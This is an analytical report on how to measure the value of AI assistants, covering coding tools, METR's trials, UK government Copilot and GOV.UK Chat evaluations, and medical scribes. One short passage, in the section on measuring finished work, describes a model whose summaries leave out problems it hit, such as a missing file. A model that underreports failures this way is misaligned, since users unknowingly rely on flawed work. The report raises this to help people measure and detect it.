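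In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub looked for a usage figure that reflected how productive Copilot made people feel. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the free preview version and matched 2,047 replies to about four weeks of usage data. Users rated their agreement with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. The acceptance rate, 27% overall, predicted this score better than any other figure they tried, including the amount of code accepted per hour.

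Acceptance rate was still a weak predictor of how productive people felt. Its correlation with their productivity scores was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.24 gives about 0.06, so acceptance rate accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those scores.

On average, 46% of a user's accepted suggestions were still unchanged after ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that this share did not correlate with how productive the user felt. They think a rough suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the programmer rewrites it. Another possibility is that people remember receiving the code more clearly than the minutes they spent fixing it. A survey of how productive users feel cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but finished tasks no faster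 with it than with an older tool.

The acceptance rate can also change while the assistant stays the same. Among American users it was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours, apparently because different people were coding. A company that signed up many hobbyists might therefore see its acceptance rate rise without improving its assistant.

Ziegler and colleagues also describe an easy way to game the acceptance rate, by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. If users had accepted 27 of 100 suggestions and rejected 73, the 27 acceptances would become 54. The rejections would stay at 73, because a user who rejects the first half never sees the second. The acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 43% (54 of 127), although users would get the same code. The researchers recommend the measure for comparing small changes to one model, but advise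 against using it as the sole test of quality.

### When a suggestion counts as accepted

Programmers sometimes insert a suggestion and then delete it, which the ordinary acceptance rate counts as a success. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, followed what happened next. Ansible is a language for automating the administration of computers, and Lightspeed, a service from the software company Red Hat, writes Ansible code from a short description. The researchers tracked 62,099 suggestions to 3,910 users. Their counts give three different acceptance rates:

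| What counts as accepted | Suggestions | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user inserted it | 40,938 | 65.9% |
| The user kept it, changed less than half and left its main command alone | 30,483 | 49.1% |
| The user kept it without any edits | 24,811 | 40.0% |

Users deleted 18% of the suggestions they had inserted and rewrote at least half the code in another 7%. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that some people found the grey preview text hard to review, so they inserted the code to read it properly before judging it. The researchers prefer the 49.1% figure, which they call the strong acceptance rate.

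Even this stricter figure does not measure accuracy. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the user changes the main command, but in 346 of the 1,710 cases where users did so, the original code was correct and they had only replaced the command's full name with a shorter one. Users may also have kept some code containing errors they did not notice.

These figures don't show that Lightspeed is more than twice as good as Copilot was. Lightspeed offers code after the user has written a description and pressed enter, whereas Copilot made suggestions unasked, so people had more reason to ignore them. The Lightspeed analysis also leaves out the 63% of users who used the service on only one day. People who found it useless are likely to be in that group.

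### A trial that measured time

Most companies buy coding assistants to save time, which researchers can measure more directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from their open-source projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

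In METR's trial, programmers had to define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. Earlier workplace studies counted lines of code, code submissions or finished requests, and found increases of 14% to 51% with AI. But AI can raise these counts by making code longer or leading people to split one job into several. When METR's programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour a task was forecast to take, so a company that counted lines would have recorded a large improvement.

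The measured times showed the opposite:

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

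In a later update, METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the measured result, so the slowdown may have been small. But even +2% is 22 percentage points away from what the programmers believed.

The measured times were also self-reported, but they were more reliable than the programmers' estimates of the time AI saved. Programmers logged how long they worked on each task, including changes after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens. To estimate the time saved, they also had to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI, and they couldn't check that guess because they did each task only once.

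The developers were otherwise reasonably good at estimating time. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. On tasks where METR allowed AI, they were also free not to use it. Usage should be a better guide to performance when people have that choice, but these developers did not realise that the tool was slowing them down.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code, both signs that it might not be saving them time. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some also found the work less tiring, so their satisfaction may have reflected a real benefit, but an employer would have been wrong to conclude from it that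 they were delivering work faster.

The result applies to a narrow setting. These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, so AI's help was measured against the speed of people who already knew the code well. Even at the time, studies in other settings found different results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

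The slowdown is also out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced with much more capable models. The trial is still useful as evidence about self-reports, because experienced programmers who had just spent weeks doing the work were wrong about whether a tool had helped them.

### How adoption removes the comparison group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

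METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because the coin flip would have meant doing half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without it.

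This is selection bias, which occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it in a way that affects the result. For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five, so the true saving is 45 of 100 hours, or 45%. If the programmer excludes three of the tasks where AI helps most, the trial's measured saving will be 30%. If the programmer excludes all five, it will be 10%.

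METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more. It had also cut programmers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to give up AI for half their tasks. Time had also become harder to measure, because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

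People who turn down paid work so as not to lose a tool must value it highly, so METR's inability to recruit them is some evidence that AI is useful, and arguably better evidence than a percentage would be. But the refusals show only that these people expect to be slower without AI, or at least to enjoy the work less, and that expectation may be wrong. The programmers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time, and many went on using the same editor.

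The difficulty is not peculiar to METR. Any organisation that gives a tool to everyone loses its baseline, and once people have changed how they work, taking the tool away from some of them no longer recreates the old conditions. METR is considering several remedies, each with a cost:

- Short, intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but they are expensive.
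- Giving everyone the same set task stops people from holding tasks back, but the task may not resemble their real work.
- Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing also deals with held-back tasks, but it makes recruitment harder and needs more people to detect the same effect.

A company that has not yet bought the tool has an easier option, because nobody has to give up something they already use. If it has more applicants than licences, it can draw lots for the first batch and compare the winners with those still waiting.

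### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are an alternative to trials, which are becoming harder to run. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

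Gains in speed can overstate gains in value because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. But if the dashboard was never important enough to spend a week on, the project has gained much less than the time saved suggests.

METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents reported. Its own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

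Respondents also estimated retrospectively that their gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3 times, although METR was then running the trial that found a slowdown. The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different people and different quantities. But METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that has both asked people about their gains and measured them. Without more such studies, nobody can say how far to discount a survey answer from 2026.

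### Three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Three British government bodies evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot at about the same time. This office assistant, which is a different product from GitHub Copilot, drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches for documents inside programs such as Word, Outlook, Excel and Teams.

The largest trial gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff in twelve organisations from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The figure comes from 7,115 users who estimated their daily saving by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators took the midpoint of each band except the highest, which they counted as 60 minutes.

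This list had no option for losing time. Someone whom Copilot slowed down by 20 minutes a day could report nothing worse than a saving of under five minutes, so the average was bound to be positive. The evaluation also had no comparison group. It does warn that the savings are self-reported and that their real effect needs further study.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used a more careful method. The department asked the holders of its 1,000 Copilot licences to keep a diary for a week, and 300 provided usable ones. For every task, they recorded how long it took, how long it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output and whether they would otherwise have done the task. If they did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent on it as a loss.

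This adjustment cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell least, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Surveys that measure only how much faster a task was don't account for tasks that nobody needed.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst then graded the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used it:

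| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 | 21 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making a slide | 11 | 19 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 13 | 42 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 8 | 8 | 4.3 | 4 |

With only two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain any of these numbers. The same people did the Excel task and the slide, so mistakes in the first may have carried over. But the exercise measured speed and accuracy directly, which the diaries could not. Diary-keepers had reported time savings on data analysis and were satisfied with at least 74% of those uses, while the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate at it.

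Of the diary-keepers, 72% were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Most of the rest did not answer. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. Productivity may still have risen, because it was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it.

The department gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, so it could have run a much better study by comparing them with similar staff who were not chosen. But it collected diaries only from people with licences, and included people without licences only in interviews and the observed tasks.

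The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and a comparison group of 2,535 without, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day on routine tasks. Licensed staff had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so the department adjusted statistically for differences in grade, age, job and attitudes to AI.

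Adjusting for interest in AI raised the estimated saving from 11 minutes (confidence interval 9 to 14) to 19 minutes (17 to 22). The intervals do not overlap, so the choice of adjustment matters more here than chance does. The department's explanation is that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's benefit. That may be true, but the survey measured interest in AI some months after the trial began, when using Copilot could already have changed people's answers. If it had, the adjustment could distort the estimate instead of correcting it.

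The department's 19 minutes is also not directly comparable with the Government Digital Service's 26. It appears to be an average over eight kinds of task, with separate estimates ranging from 9 to 26 minutes. Adding the eight estimates together would give more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe even for someone who does all eight kinds of task. The department also counted each answer at the bottom of its time band, whereas the Government Digital Service used the middle.

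| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main result | 26 minutes a day saved | 72% satisfied, no robust evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes a day saved on routine tasks |
| Source of the result | Users' estimates of their daily saving | Diaries of individual tasks, plus a few observed tasks | Surveys of users and non-users |
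| Comparison group | None | Interviews and observed tasks only | 2,535 staff without licences |
| Main weakness | No way to report lost time | Little data on productivity | Result depends on how one adjusts for interest in AI |

Adoption figures also depended on the definition of adoption. The Government Digital Service reported adoption of about 80%, counting anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the past 30 days. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations in that trial, found that 64% of its licence holders used Copilot in an average week and 30% on an average working day.

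All three evaluations are good evidence that staff liked Copilot and thought it saved them time. In the largest, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. None of the evaluations measured whether the organisations handled more cases, answered letters sooner or made fewer mistakes. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who saved time said they spent it on other work, so there ought to be a measurable gain somewhere. A benefits office could look for it by counting the claims settled correctly each week.

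### Rewarding people for using tokens

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies began to treat AI usage as a sign of good performance. They counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of a word. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that Meta held an internal competition that rewarded high token use. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that process tokens, said that something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens.

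Token counts are a worse measure than acceptance rates because they do not depend on anybody wanting the output. An AI agent that succeeds on its tenth attempt may use ten times as many tokens as one that succeeds on its first, and its user would rank higher. People can also raise their count by giving easy work to an expensive model or by having agents write things that nobody needs. Companies pay for tokens, so rewarding staff for using them encourages staff to spend more of the company's money.

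By July, companies were finding that token costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, which helped turn many of them away from rewarding high usage. A consultant at Bain & Company told the Associated Press that token costs at many large firms had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, a firm that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 programmers has a monthly bill of $4 million.

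Amazon followed on 27 October 2026 with new engineering guidelines under which using more tokens does not count as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Amazon still expects AI to be central to software engineering.

The idea behind the competitions was reasonable, since people have to try a new tool to find out what it is good for, and a firm may want to push them through the first awkward weeks. Counting how many staff have tried the tool would serve that purpose without rewarding anyone for leaving an agent running overnight.

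### Measuring finished work

A better measure counts everything that went into a finished piece of work. For software, that includes time spent on the first version, review by colleagues, rework (redoing parts that were supposed to be finished) and later fixes for defects. In an invented example, an assistant cuts the time for a first version from 60 minutes to 30, but review rises from 10 minutes to 20 and rework from 10 to 35, so the total rises from 80 minutes to 85. The programmer who wrote the first version may sincerely report that AI doubled their speed, since somebody else did much of the extra work.

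METR's first trial came close to this measure because it counted time before and after review, but it did not follow the code for months afterwards to see whether defects appeared. A company can track defects with records it already keeps, by counting how many changes its programmers later reverse or repair. It should compare similar tasks done with and without AI, since people may give AI the easy ones.

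Defect counts work less well for research or writing, where quality is a matter of judgment. An organisation can instead have experienced staff grade a sample of AI work against the standard they expect of colleagues. The Department for Business and Trade did this on a small scale in its observed tasks, with a grader using a marking scheme.

The standard should cover everything a finished job needs. Becker and colleagues report preliminary evidence that autonomous AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right on several of the projects in METR's first trial. But the agents did not meet all the requirements, and typically left out important documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Someone who only ran the code might well approve it, and a colleague would have to fill the gaps later.

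A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save time if correcting its draft takes less time than writing one. Grades measure only quality, so a company would also need to measure the hours its staff spend on corrections to find out whether the model is worth using.

As people give a model longer tasks, they see less of the work and rely more on its summary. That summary may leave out a problem that blocked the work, such as a missing file.

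A user's approval is much weaker evidence when the model has not reported a problem it ran into. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports and a missing file spoils 30 of them. If the model mentions the problem in 27 cases, users will unknowingly rely on 3 bad reports, but if it mentions the problem in only 15, they will rely on 15. The error rate is the same, but the expected harm is five times as high, and users will probably be happier because they see fewer problems. A deployer can measure this by removing a necessary file from some test tasks and counting how often the model reports that it is missing.

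## The British government's chatbot, held back until its answers were more accurate

Office staff usually know enough about their work to catch some of an assistant's mistakes, but people who ask the government about tax or benefits mostly ask because they don't know the answer. GOV.UK Chat answers such questions by searching for relevant passages in the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, with links to the source pages. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, had a prototype by July 2023 but offered the chatbot only in pilots until the spring of 2026.

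In late 2023 the team invited 1,000 people to try the chatbot. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the chatbot's answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who checked a sample of answers found that the chatbot fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK, and that a few answers contained invented information. The team held off opening the chatbot to everyone and spent two more years improving and testing it.

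The team published no minimum accuracy before releasing the chatbot. In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how accurate it was. The minister's reply (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) mentioned user testing and independent evaluation but gave no figure. A week later the team announced the release and an accuracy of 90% together. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 90% was the required standard or simply the score when the team felt ready.

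### Whether satisfaction followed accuracy

Two more pilots came before the release. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes the first, which covered only business questions. The second put the chatbot in the GOV.UK app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives results from both pilots.

| | Late 2023 | Website, from November 2024 | App, October 2025 |
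| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 invited | 10,136 users | 641 users |
| Language model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 |
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | No figure | 73% |
| Satisfied | Just under 65% | No figure | 64% |

The team reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over the same period. Satisfaction seems to have stayed level while the answers improved, but the data are too weak to be sure. The app percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45. With so few responses, the confidence interval for satisfaction runs from about 50% to 77%, so satisfaction could have risen or fallen by more than ten points since 2023. The app testers also all used Apple devices, and by 2025 many people had tried better chatbots elsewhere and may have expected more.

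The 76% is even harder to use, because the Government Digital Service calls it "our earliest benchmark" but gives no date, sample or scoring method. Its report on the 2023 pilot contains no accuracy figure, and the team seems to have written its current criteria only after early testing. The 76% may be for the version that people rated in 2023 or for a later one, and it may have been measured on different questions from the 90%.

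The 2023 pilot is better evidence, because users and experts judged the same version. Most surveyed users approved of a chatbot that the experts thought was not accurate enough for GOV.UK. A team with only the survey would have had good reason to release it.

Satisfaction also depends on speed, which can conflict with accuracy. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, partly because the team had chosen accuracy over speed. When the team simulated faster answers in a study of 144 people, satisfaction rose. A team that tried to maximise satisfaction might therefore have picked a quicker model that made more mistakes.

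### How the team checks answers

During development, GOV.UK's content designers wrote example answers, and specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, scored the chatbot's answers on tax. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record of how the tool works, describes test sets that pair each question with an "ideal answer". A language model scores the chatbot's answers for factual precision (how much of what the chatbot says is correct) and factual recall (how much of the ideal answer it includes). If an ideal answer contains five facts and the chatbot gives three of them plus one false statement, its precision is 3 out of 4 and its recall is 3 out of 5. People also assess accuracy and completeness.

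The team counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Answers that fail often deal with part of the question correctly, so not all of the remaining 10% are entirely wrong. But the standard is GOV.UK's own guidance, so a faithful summary of an out-of-date page could still pass.

In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions, enough to measure an overall accuracy of 90% to within about two percentage points. Estimates for single topics would be much less precise. GOV.UK's home page has 16 topics, so an even split would give each about 84 answers, and a score of 90% on one topic would have a confidence interval from 82% to 95%. Less popular topics would have fewer answers and wider intervals.

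*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that, since the release, an automated monitor has flagged possible problems for people to review. The monitor will miss some errors, so the team also has to review a random sample of the answers it did not flag.

### Users who trust the government's website

The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports three mistaken beliefs among users. Some thought the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, and still others thought they would spot any mistake themselves. Someone who holds any of these beliefs has little reason to check an answer.

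People who think they know a subject may be most at risk from the belief that they would spot a mistake. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants searched for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right one, as were those who considered themselves more familiar with the topic. Digital literacy and scepticism helped. The experiment did not use GOV.UK Chat, but it suggests that confident users may need warnings as much as hesitant ones.

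The team first put its warnings on a start page, but this did not work well enough. It then showed them one at a time inside the chat and asked new users to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". It also added links under each answer so that users could check the original guidance. After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be wrong, a much higher share than before, although the team had worded the question slightly differently in earlier tests.

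About one person in five still did not understand the risk, and those who understood it may not act on it. In the persuasion experiment by Jones and colleagues, people often followed an assistant they rated as wrong most of the time. A better measure of the warnings would be the share of users who open the guidance before acting on an answer.

Trust in the website also affects how good the answers need to be. The Government Digital Service reports that its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. But if people check an answer from GOV.UK less often than one from ChatGPT, the government's chatbot could still do more harm.

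### What a 10% shortfall amounts to

The team made the chatbot available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. In the seven weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the chatbot performed as well as it had in the recent pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). If 10% of the answers fell short, that would be about 1,500 answers, or roughly 30 a day, and they could have reached up to one user in five.

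This estimate is probably a little high, because the chatbot doesn't answer every question. It answered 88% of the questions within its scope in the latest tests. If it answered the same share of all 15,000 questions, it gave 13,200 answers, of which about 1,320 fell short.

The chatbot would give far more flawed answers if it took over much of the work of government helplines. The launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, says that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. At one question per call, that would mean 50,000 answers a day, 5,000 of them flawed at 90% accuracy. Even at 98% accuracy, it would give 1,000 flawed answers a day, over thirty times as many as in the first seven weeks. Accuracy that is tolerable in a pilot may not be acceptable at that scale,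 particularly if the team cannot follow up each serious mistake.

### A wasted click or a lost childcare payment

Mistakes in some of these answers do little harm. If the chatbot leaves out a detail about renewing a driving licence, the user may open one more page, but other answers affect thousands of pounds.

Around the launch, *The Times* reported that Dan Neidle, a tax expert, had criticised the chatbot's answers on childcare. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) notes that the criticism also covered capital gains tax. The childcare criticism concerned Tax-Free Childcare, in which the government adds £2 to every £8 that a parent pays in. The scheme is worth up to £2,000 a year for most children, according to Childcare Choices' *Tax-Free Childcare*. A family loses it if either parent expects an adjusted net income above £100,000. Adjusted net income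 includes income such as savings interest and subtracts some pension contributions.

Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* gives the fullest account of the exchange. Asked what would happen if someone's income rose from £99,000 to £100,000, the chatbot reportedly replied that the person would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit that applied at that level.

The conclusion might have been right, because an income of exactly £100,000 is not above the limit. But a parent who also had £500 of taxable savings interest would be over it, and with two children could lose £4,000 a year. That parent might have kept the money by paying slightly more into a pension, but only if they knew about the limit. The government told National Technology News (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*) that the replies to Neidle were appropriate. This is hard to accept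 for the childcare answer as reported, because the team's own criteria require an answer to include all necessary details.

A wrong "no" can also cost parents money. Not knowing they were eligible does not entitle them to claim Tax-Free Childcare for earlier months. A parent who wrongly believes they earn too much can lose up to £500 per child every three months until they find out.

Tests by outsiders suggest that tax answers may be worse than average. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked the chatbot a small sample of common tax questions in May 2026, and the accuracy of the answers seemed to be below 90% (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, when tax may be due as if they had sold it at market value. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they would not have to repay their winter fuel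 payment, which is wrong if other income takes them above £35,000. The rest of the answer suggested checking this, but a user might stop reading after the "no".

According to the consumer organisation Which?, people who follow a wrong answer still owe the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC must sometimes stand by its own incorrect advice, but only if relying on it was reasonable. Because the app repeatedly tells people to check its answers, it is harder for them to get a penalty cancelled. The bill may arrive a year after the conversation, long after any satisfaction survey.

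### What people find without the chatbot

The chatbot's defenders can reply that its answers need only be better than what people would otherwise find. The team's published results include no accuracy figure for human advisers, so they do not support the claim that Ian Murray, then the minister responsible for digital government, made to *The Times* that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". Public Sector Network adds that an adviser can ask about someone's circumstances or pass them to a specialist, so the fair comparison is with the whole helpline service. GOV.UK Chat can ask a clarifying question, but it cannot yet transfer anyone to an adviser.

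There is better evidence that some alternatives are bad. In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Broome (2026) quotes civil servants who described a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity. The AI summary gave £40 by post or £13 online, while the current company registration fees were £124 and £100. Three quarters of British adults who use the internet read such summaries at least sometimes. If the government had held its chatbot back longer, many people would have relied on these summaries instead.

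*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose models on questions generated from GOV.UK pages and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it matched a reference answer. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, because most of its answers were close to perfect and some were very poor. No model declined more than 1.6% of the questions. One model wrongly told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, according to the Open Data Institute, which led the research.

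These scores are not directly comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, which is the share of answers that met a standard. They also depend on reference answers that another AI model wrote. Still, a general chatbot that almost never declines to answer can give a confident wrong answer to a question that GOV.UK Chat would decline.

The most direct evidence that an imperfect chatbot can help comes from the United States. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. They randomly assigned who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot and how accurate those suggestions were.

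| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers with a chatbot about as accurate as GOV.UK Chat did much better than those without one. But wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by two thirds on the easy questions, which they would mostly have answered correctly alone. The experiment also understates how well people do without a chatbot, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, while someone in Britain without the chatbot can still search GOV.UK.

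The British team compared its chatbot with the website only on convenience. In the web pilot, people found it faster and easier than browsing and about as good as the site's search, but this does not show which method led more people to the right conclusion. To find out, the team could randomly assign people to the chatbot, GOV.UK's search, a consumer assistant or a helpline, give them all the same realistic questions, and have experts grade what each person would do next. The team already has much of the method in place, having run 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each.

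### A separate limit for each topic

An overall accuracy of 90% could mean 90% on every topic, or 98% on the easiest four fifths of questions and 58% on the hardest fifth. A minimum accuracy for the whole chatbot would not distinguish between these cases, although the second is far more dangerous if the hard questions are about tax and benefits.

A deployer can instead work out a limit for each topic from expected harm. Suppose that it will tolerate an average loss of £1 per answer. The highest acceptable error rate is then £1 divided by the average loss from a flawed answer, after allowing for the errors that users catch. With invented figures:

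| Question | Loss if the user misses the error | Share of errors that users miss | Highest acceptable error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the form to renew a driving licence? | £1 | 10% | No limit from harm alone |
| How much does a permit cost? | £20 | 50% | 10% |
| Can I still get Tax-Free Childcare? | £2,000 | 80% | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600 |

A chatbot with 90% accuracy on each topic would just meet the limit for permits, but its error rate would be 160 times the limit for childcare. The driving licence question has no limit based on harm, though a chatbot that often got it wrong would be useless.

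The acceptable error rate for childcare answers would also be hard to verify. Even if the chatbot made no errors in testing, the team would need about 4,800 test answers to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1 in 1,600. Changing how the chatbot handles these questions would be more practical. It could state the £100,000 limit every time, ask about other income, and send the user to the official childcare calculator. If users then missed only 5% of the errors, the acceptable error rate would rise from 0.06% to 1%.

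GOV.UK Chat already has some limits of this kind. It refuses to advise on reducing inheritance tax, and it offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers are accurate. It already sorts questions by type before answering, so it could probably sort them by topic too. The team has ruled out fixes for individual queries because they would not work across hundreds of thousands of pages. A rule for all questions about eligibility would avoid that problem.

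Refusing to answer can also harm people. According to the launch announcement, retired people often miss out on money because they do not know about it or find the process daunting. For example, if the chatbot wrongly tells a pensioner that they might qualify for Pension Credit, which tops up low incomes in retirement, they may waste an hour on an application, but if it wrongly tells them that they don't qualify, they may go without the money for years. The limit on wrongly discouraging people should therefore be much stricter than the limit on wrongly encouraging them, and in doubtful cases the chatbot should suggest that people apply.

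## AI that drafts medical notes: satisfied doctors and errors graded by severity

Doctors who use an AI scribe took part in the conversation it summarises, so they are better placed to judge its output than users of GOV.UK Chat, most of whom cannot tell whether an answer is right. The scribe records a consultation, transcribes it, works out who said what, and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The doctor edits and signs the draft, and other clinicians later rely on the note when they treat the patient.

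Drafts contain errors, and people are usually reassured that a doctor signs every note. How much this protects patients depends on how many errors the doctor misses and how harmful those errors are, which satisfaction surveys do not measure.

### Satisfaction, burnout and time

Doctors have taken up AI scribes quickly. More than 5,000 physicians take part in Ontario's scribe programme, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Ekstrom (2026) writes in *Beyond Time Saved* that more than 7,000 physicians at Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, have used a scribe, and that 70% of users reported less burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from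 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.

That study compared clinicians with themselves a month earlier and had no control group, so the scribe may not explain the whole fall. Randomised trials give firmer evidence. The systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* describes one in which 238 doctors from 14 specialties either used one of two scribes or worked as usual. The scribe users reported significantly lower task load and less exhaustion. Doctors are good judges of their own exhaustion, so a survey is a sensible way to measure it.

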